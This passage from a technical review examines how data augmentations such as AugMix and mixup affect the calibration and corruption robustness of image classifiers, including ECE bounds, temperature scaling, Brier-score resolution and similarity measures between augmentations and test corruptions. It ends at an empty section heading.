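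Suppose a network is 90% confident on average, is right 70% of the time and is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE is 20 points. Two quite different changes bring it down to 8:

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| After a gain in accuracy | 93% | 85% | 8 points |
| After a loss of confidence | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

The gap, confidence minus accuracy, falls by 12 points for both networks. For the more accurate network, confidence rises by 3 points and accuracy by 15. For the less confident one, confidence falls by 12 points and accuracy doesn't change.

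Accuracy also limits overconfidence. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so a bin cannot be overconfident by more than the fraction of its predictions that are wrong. Across all bins, overconfidence can therefore contribute no more to the ECE than the network's error rate. For example, it can contribute at most 29 points for a network that gets 29% of images wrong, and 12.5 points for one that gets 12.5% wrong. Papers rarely report whether a network is overconfident or underconfident, but if its ECE is higher than its error rate, at least the excess must come from underconfidence.

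### Reading AugMix's calibration results

Hendrycks and colleagues measured error and RMS calibration error, both as percentages, for seven kinds of training, and averaged each over four networks. One of the seven, adversarial training, uses images with tiny changes calculated to mislead the network.

| Training | Clean error | Clean calibration error | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-10-C calibration error |
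|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 5.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 4.7 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 4.2 | 30.3 | 19.6 |
| AutoAugment* | 5.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 17.4 |
| Adversarial | 17.3 | 11.0 | 27.2 | 11.9 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 13.9 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 3.6 | 12.5 | 8.5 |

Adversarial training nearly halves the calibration error on corrupted images, while the error rate falls by only 1.8 points. For the wide residual network alone, the error rate falls from 26.9% to 26.2% and the calibration error from 27.6% to 10.6%. Fewer mistakes cannot explain much of the drop in calibration error, so these networks must be less confident. But on clean images, they make three times as many mistakes as standard networks and have about twice the calibration error.

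Mixup follows a similar pattern with a smaller drawback. Its calibration error on corrupted images falls by 11.6 points and its error rate by 5.5, so higher accuracy probably accounts for less than half of the calibration gain. Its higher calibration error on clean images probably comes from underconfidence, since the model classifies nearly 95% of them correctly, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

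AugMix lowers both error rate and calibration error on clean and corrupted images. On corrupted images, its error rate falls by 16.5 points and its calibration error by 14.5, so the extra accuracy would be enough to explain the whole calibration gain even if confidence had stayed the same. The gain on clean images is harder to explain this way, because calibration error falls by 2.1 points and the error rate by only 0.3.

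Calibration can improve without accuracy improving. Models trained with CutMix make slightly more mistakes on corrupted images than models trained the standard way, but they are better calibrated.

Some of the measured calibration error is sampling noise, which also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) shows that a bin with few images gives an imprecise estimate of its accuracy, which makes the gap between confidence and accuracy look larger on average. The noise is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. For a group of ResNets tested on clean ImageNet, the number of bins determined whether the more accurate networks seemed better or worse calibrated.

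Sampling noise explains almost none of the difference in RMS calibration error between the standard networks (23.0%) and AugMix (8.5%). Hendrycks and colleagues use 100 predictions per bin, so a perfectly calibrated network that made every prediction with the same confidence would still show an error of about $\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.29/100}$, or 4.5%, at 71% accuracy, and 3.3% at 87.5% accuracy. Because the errors combine as squares, removing this noise would lower the standard networks' error only to about 22.5% and AugMix's to about 7.8%.

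### Mixup and ensembles

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found direct evidence that mixup makes networks underconfident. Since ensembles and mixup each seemed to improve calibration, they expected the combination to do better still. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested mixup with ensembles of separately trained networks, ensembles whose members share most of their weights (BatchEnsemble), and dropout ensembles. With all three, mixup raised the ensemble's accuracy on clean images but worsened its calibration.

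Wen and colleagues explain this by distinguishing uncertainty due to an ambiguous image from uncertainty about which of several plausible networks is right. An ensemble captures the second kind, because averaging lowers confidence wherever its members' predictions differ. Mixup's blended labels already lower each member's confidence, even on unambiguous images, and averaging then lowers it further. Strong label smoothing had the same effect.

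Their remedy, CAMixup, checks each class after every pass through the training data. It applies mixup only to classes where the network's confidence on held-out images exceeds its accuracy. With BatchEnsemble, this meant mixing cats and dogs in more than 80% of the passes and cars and ships in fewer than 10%. The results for ensembles of four separately trained networks on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
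|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 96.66% | 0.78% | 76.80% | 9.8% |
| Mixup | 97.11% | 6.15% | 83.33% | 8.0% |
| CAMixup | 96.95% | 1.92% | 83.01% | 4.4% |
| AugMix | 97.39% | 0.59% | 89.50% | 3.3% |

The mixup ensemble gets only 2.89% of the clean images wrong, so more than half of its 6.15% ECE must come from underconfidence. Wen and colleagues argue that underconfidence does no harm on corrupted images because networks tend to be overconfident there. The table suggests this is only partly true, since the mixup and CAMixup ensembles are almost equally accurate on corrupted images, but CAMixup, which mixes less, has little more than half the ECE. Mixup probably made its ensemble underconfident on the milder corruptions too.

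In these results, AugMix narrowed the gap between the ensemble's average confidence and its accuracy on corrupted images almost entirely by raising accuracy. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 76.80 + 9.8 = 86.6% for the ensemble without mixup and at least 89.50 − 3.3 = 86.2% for the AugMix ensemble. AugMix therefore lowered average confidence by at most 0.4 points, and may well have raised it, while accuracy rose by 12.7 points. This fits how AugMix works, since it changes the images but leaves the labels hard. It also fits Wen and colleagues' finding of no underconfidence when they combined AugMix with ensembles.

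The limits are looser elsewhere. AugMix could have lowered average confidence by up to 3.5 points with BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, and by up to 6.4 points with separately trained networks on CIFAR-100. Both limits are well below the accuracy gains of 12.0 and 14.1 points.

### Changes in calibration at equal accuracy

Hu and colleagues provide the opposite case, in which calibration changes a great deal and accuracy hardly at all. They added their penalty on sharp changes in the loss to three mixing methods, including Manifold Mixup, which blends a network's internal features. A small wide residual network gave these results on CIFAR-10-C:

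| Method | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | ECE without penalty | ECE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 77.96% | 78.72% | 16.69% | 9.67% |
| Manifold Mixup | 75.38% | 75.65% | 11.41% | 9.65% |
| NoisyMix | 90.50% | 90.18% | 10.97% | 6.46% |

The penalty lowers the ECE by between 1.8 and 7.0 points, while accuracy changes by less than one point. However, each comparison is with the same mixing method without the penalty, not with ordinary training, which reached 74.37% accuracy and an ECE of 17.95%. Compared with ordinary training, mixup without the penalty raised accuracy by 3.6 points but lowered the ECE by only 1.3 points. Mixup may have replaced much of the ordinary network's overconfidence with underconfidence, which raises the ECE in the same way.

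Mixing strength alone can have an even larger effect. Hu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network with NoisyMix at different mixing strengths $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.2 to 1 barely changed its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C (91.49% and 91.45%) but increased its ECE from 4.17% to 21.17%. At $\alpha = 1$ the network misclassified 8.55% of images, so overconfidence can account for at most 8.55 points of its ECE, and at least 12.6 points are underconfidence. NoisyMix's poor ECE therefore comes mostly from low confidence on corrupted images that it classifies correctly.

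The penalty seems to work by restoring some of the lost confidence. Very weak mixing leaves little to restore, and at $\alpha = 0.2$ the penalty slightly raised mixup's ECE on CIFAR-10-C, from 10.14% to 10.98%. Small differences in this study may be noise, since every result comes from a single random seed. One NoisyMix setting with the penalty appears in two tables, from runs on different hardware, with an ECE of 7.60% in one and 10.72% in the other. A gap of 17 points is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

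Even with standard training, networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ in calibration. In the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, a ResNeXt misclassified 27.5% of the corrupted images and had a calibration error of 16.4%, while a wide residual network misclassified 26.9% and had a calibration error of 27.6%.

Minderer and colleagues compared calibration with accuracy across 180 models from 16 families. On corrupted and naturally shifted images, less accurate models were usually also worse calibrated. They expected some correlation, because random noise in a network's outputs causes both wrong answers and wrong confidence. But calibration differed between families even at equal accuracy. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which do not use convolutions, lost calibration more slowly than the other families as the corruptions of ImageNet-C became more severe.

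Their results on clean images also show that accuracy can improve without calibration improving. They compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. More data made the networks more accurate, but one ResNet's ECE after temperature scaling barely changed (1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%). Training another ResNet for longer lowered its error from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Accuracy and calibration are clearly related under shift, but better accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration.

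Comparing networks at equal accuracy is awkward on CIFAR-10-C because corruptions of the same nominal severity differ greatly in difficulty. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy can differ by more than 40 points between corruption types at the same level. They propose new severity settings, tuned so that a ResNet's accuracy falls from about 85% to 50% over the five levels for every corruption. These settings would make calibration results easier to compare across corruptions, but so far Hu and colleagues have used them to report only accuracy.

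### Comparison after temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is another way to separate the effects. A researcher fits one temperature to each network on clean validation images, then compares the networks again. If an augmentation only lowered the network's confidence on all images, temperature scaling can give the ordinary network the same benefit, and the augmentation's advantage should disappear. Any advantage that remains must come from better accuracy or from confidence that responds better to individual images. Because temperature scaling does not remove the effect of accuracy, it works best together with a comparison at equal accuracy.

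Minderer and colleagues trained versions of one network with different amounts of label smoothing and measured their ECE on ImageNet-C before and after temperature scaling. Before scaling, a network trained with some smoothing had the lowest ECE at every corruption severity, though the best amount of smoothing depended on the severity. After scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity.

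They had noticed the same thing in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, the only family in their study that used label smoothing. Its calibration seemed to improve as the corruptions became more severe. These networks were underconfident on clean images, and corruption pushes networks towards overconfidence, so the two errors cancelled. After temperature scaling, their calibration got worse under shift, as it did for every other family.

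Mixup softens labels too, so its advantage might disappear in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, tested this with four sizes of ResNet, four datasets and three mixing strengths. Before temperature scaling, mixup gave a lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of the comparisons. After scaling it was worse in nearly 82%. These are the results for ResNet-50:

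| Dataset | Training | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 3.99% | 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup, α = 1 | 11.5% | 0.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 12.5% | 2.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup, α = 0.1 | 6.63% | 1.87% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 20.5% | 1.23% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Mixup, α = 0.5 | 3.92% | 1.46% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, mixup leads by more than 16 points before temperature scaling and trails by 0.2 after it. The deficits after scaling are mostly small, so it may be fairer to call mixup unnecessary for calibration than harmful, and on CIFAR-100 with weak mixing it kept a real advantage. Choosing $\alpha$ well also matters far less once a temperature corrects the average confidence.

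Wang and colleagues then tested the components of mixup separately to find the cause. Versions that softened the labels had a much higher ECE after temperature scaling than versions that mixed images but kept hard labels, though the hard-label versions were less accurate than full mixup. Thulasidasan and colleagues had found that mixup loses its calibration benefit without blended labels. The two results seem to conflict, but they are consistent if blended labels mainly lower confidence, which helps an uncorrected network and leaves less for temperature scaling to improve.

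Other researchers have raised the same problem of unstable rankings. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023), which proposes a mixup variant with a better balance between accuracy and calibration, warns that the order of methods can change after temperature scaling. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023) defends mixup from another direction. It argues that for some data distributions no correction after training is enough, and that good calibration there can require augmentation or a different loss. (The overlaps in its title belong to the data distribution and have nothing to do with test corruptions.)

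Wang and colleagues ran these comparisons on ordinary test images, so they do not directly show what happens on CIFAR-10-C. A temperature fitted on clean images often lowers confidence too little on corrupted ones, so a method that lowers it further could still help. Wen and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved CAMixup's calibration on clean images but not on corrupted ones. Mixup could therefore keep an advantage on corrupted images after scaling, although the label-smoothing results make this less likely.

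### What the Brier score adds

Unlike the ECE, the narrow Brier score reflects whether a network can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. This becomes visible when its refinement term is split in two:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathrm{RMS}^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{A(1-A)}_{\text{from accuracy}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(a-A)^2\bigr]}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Here $A$ is the overall accuracy and $a$ is the accuracy at each level of confidence. Resolution is high when the network is right much more often at high confidence than at low confidence, and zero when its accuracy is the same at every level of confidence.

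After the network in the first example became less confident, it had 70% accuracy and 78% average confidence. It might be 78% confident about every image. Or it might be 98% confident about an easy half, where it is right 90% of the time, and 58% confident about a hard half, where it is right 50% of the time. The third row shows the network that became more accurate, which is 93% confident about every image.

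| Network | ECE | Calibration | From accuracy | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% accurate, same confidence throughout | 8 points | 0.0064 | 0.2100 | 0 | 0.2164 |
| 70% accurate, separates easy from hard | 8 points | 0.0064 | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 0.1764 |
| 85% accurate, same confidence throughout | 8 points | 0.0064 | 0.1275 | 0 | 0.1339 |

All three networks have the same ECE. The second network improves its Brier score by separating easy images from hard ones, but the third has the best Brier score even though it cannot separate them at all. A better Brier score can therefore come from accuracy alone. Hendrycks and colleagues report that AugMix improves both the Brier score and the RMS calibration error on ImageNet-C, but AugMix also makes fewer mistakes there, so these improvements do not show that its confidence is more informative.

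A researcher who knows the accuracy, the RMS calibration error and the narrow Brier score can work out the resolution by subtraction. Comparing resolution between networks with very different accuracy still requires care, because resolution cannot exceed $A(1-A)$. The maximum is 0.109 for a network with 87.5% accuracy and 0.206 for one with 71% accuracy.

To adjust for accuracy, Minderer and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts each model's Brier score from its error rate, then measure how far the model lies above or below the line. The largest Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers also did well on this measure. Applying the same adjustment to networks trained with different augmentations would show whether those trained with AugMix have better Brier scores than their error rates predict.

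### Consequences for the overlap objection

A calibration gain that comes from higher accuracy is at least as useful to a user as any other, provided that the higher accuracy persists. Minderer and colleagues considered a user who can refer doubtful cases to a person at a fixed cost. They compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had a lower total cost at any referral rate up to 70%.

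A calibration gain that comes from higher accuracy can disappear when accuracy falls on other corruptions. Suppose an augmentation raises benchmark accuracy from 70% to 85% because it resembles the test corruptions, and average confidence rises from 90% to 93%. On an unfamiliar corruption, accuracy might return to 70%. If confidence stays at 93%, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 23 points, compared with 20 before the augmentation. The overlap objection therefore applies in full to calibration gains that come from accuracy, and AugMix's gain on CIFAR-10-C seems to be mostly of this kind. Only tests on corruptions unlike AugMix's augmentations can show whether its confidence stays high on them.

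Lower confidence is more likely to carry over to corruptions unlike the training images. If a corruption cuts accuracy to 70%, a network that is 78% confident will have a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than an ordinary network that is 90% confident, whether or not its training images resembled that corruption. Lower confidence also worsens calibration on easy images, as mixup's results on clean images show. Nor does it indicate that an image is unfamiliar, because confidence is already low on familiar images.

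One result from Wen and colleagues comes closer to such a warning. On CIFAR-100-C, CAMixup with BatchEnsemble raised accuracy from 54.1% to 59.7% and lowered the ECE from 19.1% to 8.9%, a larger drop than the gain in accuracy can explain. If the ensemble without mixup was overconfident throughout, CAMixup lowered average confidence on corrupted images by at least 4.6 points. It cannot have lowered average confidence on clean images by more than 4.0 points, and the ECE on those images improved from 2.8% to 2.3%. Confidence therefore fell more on corrupted images, although CAMixup trains on nothing like noise or fog. These averages do not show whether confidence fell on the images the ensemble got wrong, which resolution would measure.

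## Controlled experiments on similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions

The overlap objection is based on the assumption that a network learns to handle the image changes it trains on and similar ones, but little else. Early studies checked this by training a network on one distortion and testing it on another. Later studies measured how similar the training and test distortions were and compared that similarity with the error rate.

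### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on sharp ImageNet photographs, and trained it for three more epochs on various mixtures of sharp and blurred ones. They simulated defocus with a disk-shaped filter, horizontal motion with a row of equal weights, and camera shake with random curved paths. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct class is among the network's five most probable.

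| Further training on | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.9 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp, defocus 4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 81.1 |
| Sharp, defocus 8 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Sharp, defocus 2 to 8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Defocus 8 only | 16.1 | 67.0 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |
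| Sharp, camera shake | 90.6 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |

Training on camera shake helped with every blur in the table. Training on a mix of sharp and defocused images raised accuracy on camera shake by 4 to 12 points but lowered it on horizontal motion by 2 to 3. Vasiljevic and colleagues think this is because defocus removes fine detail in all directions, while straight motion removes it in only one. Hendrycks and Dietterich's warning that training on one blur is not enough for another therefore holds for only some pairs of blurs.

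Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found much less transfer. They trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch, each on a different distortion, to sort photographs into 16 everyday classes, such as dog and car. Each network beat human observers on its own distortion, but training on one distortion helped only slightly with a few of the others and worsened performance on some. The most striking failure was between uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other, although people see little difference between them.

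Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two types of noise. The networks still did poorly on the missing noise, with accuracy of about 11% to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise and 6.25% for guessing.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, object that Geirhos and colleagues used far stronger noise than they did. Geirhos and colleagues trained with salt-and-pepper noise at levels from 0% to 95% of pixels, and half of the levels replaced at least 50%. Rusak and colleagues tuned the strength of Gaussian noise, added it to only half of the images in each batch, and started from a trained network. Their method beat almost all earlier ones on ImageNet-C, and they report that it also helped with corruptions the network had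 not trained on. Geirhos and colleagues' negative result may therefore be specific to severe distortions. They also added uniform noise to images that had been converted to greyscale and reduced to 30% contrast, so their uniform and salt-and-pepper conditions differed in more than the type of noise.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) ran a similar leave-one-out test with the milder corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and got much better results. For each of 13 corruptions, they trained a network on the others at the same severity and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% with ordinary training to 93.4%, with speckle and impulse noise still in the training set. Accuracy on fog hardly changed (90.0% and 90.6%), and on brightness it fell slightly, from 94.9% to 94.1%. Ordinary networks already handle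 both fairly well, so there was less to gain.

### How permitted operations can reproduce an excluded corruption

These experiments train on distortions openly. AugMix excludes noise and blur, but its other operations can still produce something close to a blur. Consider one row of pixels, where $x(i)$ is the brightness at position $i$. Shifting the row $k$ places to the right puts $x(i-k)$ at position $i$. Adding up several shifted copies with weights $w_k$ gives

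$$y(i) = \sum_k w_k\, x(i-k)$$

This is a convolution, an operation that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Motion blur has the same formula. An object moves across several pixels while the shutter is open. Each pixel records an average of the light that falls on it during that time. For steady motion over $L$ pixels, every weight is $1/L$.

The example below averages a row with two shifted copies of itself, filling the gaps at the left edge with 30.

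| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shifted by 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Shifted by 2 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 30 |

A motion blur three pixels long gives exactly the bottom row. AugMix uses random weights, so its blur is usually uneven. With weights of 0.4 for the original and 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12 for copies shifted by one, two and three pixels, the row becomes 30, 30, 54, 60, 49.8, 42.6 and 33.6. When the shifts are large, the copies look separate instead of smeared together, so only some AugMix images resemble motion blur.

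Colour operations cannot do this because they map each pixel value to a new one by the same rule across the whole image. Two pixels that start equal therefore stay equal, even after averaging several recoloured copies. In the table, positions 1 and 5 both start at 30 but end at 30 and 60, which no mixture of colour operations could produce.

Mintun and colleagues checked this with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each using a single basic operation and overlaying its results as in AugMix, then tested them all on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained with geometric operations clearly outperformed one trained on clean images, while those trained with colour operations did no better than it.

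Later augmentations get even closer to the test corruptions without breaking the rule. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) combines random distortions of shape and colour with random convolution filters. Blurs are also convolutions, so these filters include blurs up to the size of the filter, although a randomly drawn filter will rarely be smooth. *PRIME* leaves out added noise because most benchmarks disallow it. Its ResNet-50 has an mCE of 57.5 on ImageNet-C, compared with 65.3 for AugMix. Modas and colleagues suggest that their operations cover a larger space of corruptions than AugMix's. Wider coverage should also help with unfamiliar corruptions, but a better score on the 15 test corruptions does not show that it does.

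### Measuring the distance between augmentations and corruptions

To compare image changes that use different algorithms, Mintun and colleagues look at their effect on a trained network. They take a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the default augmentation and read off the values in its last hidden layer, the layer just before the class scores. Let $\hat f(x)$ be these values for an image $x$. They describe an image change $t$ by how far it moves the values on average:

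$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\bigr]$$

The average uses the same 100 images for every change. Two changes are perceptually similar if their $f$ values are close, even if the programs that produce them work very differently.

An augmentation scheme produces many different changes, so it is a cloud of points in this space, and so is a corruption. One way to compare two clouds is to measure the distance between their centres. Mintun and colleagues call this MMD, after the maximum mean discrepancy used in statistics:

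$$d_{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bigl\|\,\mathbb{E}_{a}[f(a)] - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\bigr\|$$

Here $a$ is a random augmentation and $c$ a random version of the corruption. Their own measure, the minimal sample distance (MSD), takes the distance from the centre of the corruption to the nearest augmentation in a large sample $\mathbb{A}$:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \bigl\|\,f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\,\bigr\|$$

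They sample 100,000 augmentations and average the corruption over 100 versions.

The two measures can rank schemes in opposite orders. Suppose the space has two dimensions and the corruption is centred at (10, 0). A broad scheme produces augmentations at (10, 1), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −11). A narrow scheme produces them at (5, 0), (6, 0), (5, 1) and (6, −1).

| Scheme | Centre | Distance between centres | Distance to nearest sample |
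|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (0, 0) | 10 | 1 |
| Narrow | (5.5, 0) | 4.5 | 4 |

The narrow scheme is closer to the corruption on average, but only the broad scheme produces examples very similar to it. If a network needs only a few similar examples, the broad scheme should give lower error.

Mintun and colleagues tested whether a few examples are enough. They trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, varied the share of impulse noise, and tested on impulse noise. If the share of impulse noise is $q$, the centre of the mixture lies at $q\,c_{\text{noise}} + (1-q)\,c_{\text{blur}}$, so its distance from the impulse-noise centre is

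$$(1-q)\,\|c_{\text{blur}} - c_{\text{noise}}\|$$

The distance between centres grows linearly as $q$ falls, but the error rate stayed low until there was almost no impulse noise left in training, and the MSD also stayed low. Mintun and colleagues attribute this to neural networks' ability to memorise rare examples. Even at a share of 5%, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images includes about 2,500 with impulse noise, while the distance between centres is already at 95% of its maximum.

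The overlap objection can therefore apply even when an augmentation scheme differs greatly from a corruption overall, because the scheme can still produce enough similar images to prepare a network for it.

### The 512 augmentation schemes

Mintun and colleagues then compared the MSD with the error rate on a larger scale. They made an augmentation scheme from each subset of AugMix's nine basic operations (five geometric and four colour), which gives $2^9 = 512$ schemes. They trained a network with each scheme, tested it on every corruption in CIFAR-10-C, and calculated the rank correlation between MSD and error. A rank correlation of 1 means that the schemes are in the same order by distance as by error, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. They repeated the calculation with features from a VGG network to check that the results did not depend on one feature extractor.

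| Test corruption | Rank correlation | With VGG features |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Shot noise | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Zoom blur | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Glass blur | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fog | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Frost | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Snow | 0.65 | 0.53 |
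| Pixelation | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| JPEG compression | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Brightness | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The correlation between MSD and error is above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, but the distance between centres usually predicts error poorly. A weaker correlation with MSD remains even when a network adapts only its normalization statistics to the augmented images.

Individual operations bring a scheme closer to the corruptions they visually resemble. Schemes with horizontal shifts are closer to motion blur than schemes without them. Schemes with solarizing, which inverts part of the brightness range, are closer to impulse noise, because both can put bright pixels where they don't belong. Horizontal shifts don't bring a scheme noticeably closer to impulse noise, and solarizing doesn't bring one noticeably closer to motion blur.

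Published augmentations follow the same general trend. Patch Gaussian is close to the three noise corruptions, as expected, but also to glass blur, which swaps nearby pixels at random and so leaves a noisy texture. AutoAugment is close to contrast and defocus blur. Mintun and colleagues kept AutoAugment's contrast operation in this comparison so that they could treat identical and similar changes alike.

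The correlations do not prove that similarity lowers the error. The 512 schemes are combinations of nine operations, so they are far from 512 independent trials. Half of them include horizontal shifts, and that one operation could account for much of the correlation on motion blur. The number of operations in a scheme could also confound the correlations, because a scheme with more operations has more chances to produce something similar to a given corruption, and more varied training may lower the error for other reasons.

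The measure also correlates poorly with error on brightness, pixelation and JPEG compression. Mintun and colleagues suggest that it fails on brightness because brightness is a single property that differs a lot between images. Averaging over images may make this worse, since a change that moves the features of dark and light photographs in opposite directions can average out to almost nothing. Ordinary networks are also nearly as accurate on brightened images as on clean ones, which leaves little error to predict. Pixelation and JPEG compression reduce accuracy much more, so a lack of errors cannot explain the low correlations there.

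Mintun and colleagues add that MSD does not cover more complicated methods such as Stylized-ImageNet. Some of the best recent results use such methods. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C after training on synthetic images repainted in various styles. MSD may not be able to show how much of that accuracy comes from similarity to the test corruptions.

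### Choosing training transforms by their distance

A second experiment by Mintun and colleagues is better evidence of cause, because it varies similarity within a single augmentation method. They drew 100,000 random AugMix transforms and sorted them by distance to the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They then trained networks, without AugMix's consistency loss, on a fixed subset made up of the closest transforms, the farthest or a random selection.

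About 1,000 random transforms were enough to match ordinary AugMix training, which would draw around 5 million different ones. About 100 of the transforms closest to the test corruptions were enough to do better than ordinary AugMix, but only by about 1 percentage point. The farthest transforms lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

The small improvement from the closest transforms is consistent with the mixing test. Ordinary AugMix already includes similar transforms sometimes, and training on them constantly adds little. The farthest transforms made results worse, which shows that the choice of training transforms matters, although distance may not be the only reason. A transform can be far from every corruption because it changes the image drastically, and very distorted training images may be less useful for any test.

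A loss of 5 points is also much smaller than AugMix's gain, which was about 14 points without the consistency loss in the ablation by Hendrycks and colleagues. If that figure roughly applies here, a network trained on the farthest transforms would still be about 9 points better than one with standard training, so most of AugMix's gain would not depend on its closest matches to the benchmark. But the farthest transforms may still be fairly similar to some of the corruptions, so this does not show that the remaining gain is general.

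### Frequency as another explanation

Yin and colleagues explain the effects of augmentation by the frequencies in an image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail and texture. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Random noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so compared with a photograph it is rich in high ones, while fog and contrast changes act mainly on the low ones. To place a corruption $C$ on this scale, Yin and colleagues take the difference it makes to an image $X$ and calculate how much of its energy survives a filter $H$ that keeps only high frequencies:

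$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

Their hypothesis is that training on Gaussian noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad shapes. This should help when a corruption damages fine detail and hurt when it damages broad areas. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent:

| Test corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
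|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 86 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 71 |
| JPEG compression | 80 | 91 | 81 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 76 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 85 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 95 |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy on pixelation by 17 points and on JPEG compression by 11, although neither looks much like random noise. It lowered accuracy on fog by 18 points and on contrast by 25. If the hypothesis is right, the gains and losses come from the same change in what the network relies on. The gains are a form of generalization, but only to corruptions that damage fine detail.

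The same account could explain why AugMix improves noise robustness without adding noise. Averaging shifted copies of a photograph weakens its fine detail, so a network trained on these images may learn to depend less on that detail.

AutoAugment improved robustness to almost every corruption, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the variety of its operations. They had removed its brightness and contrast operations, but its large gain on the contrast corruption may still reflect some overlap, because AutoAugment normally includes other operations that change contrast by stretching or equalizing the range of brightness.

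Yin and colleagues found evidence against the frequency account when they trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as the fog corruption. Accuracy on fog fell rather than rose, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lightest level and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest. They suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, where photographs carry most of their information. An augmentation can therefore closely match a corruption by one measure and still make the network worse at handling it, so any claim of overlap depends on the measure used.

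Besides augmentation, a network's dataset and architecture affect which frequencies it is sensitive to, as Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*.

### Measuring similarity by cross-training

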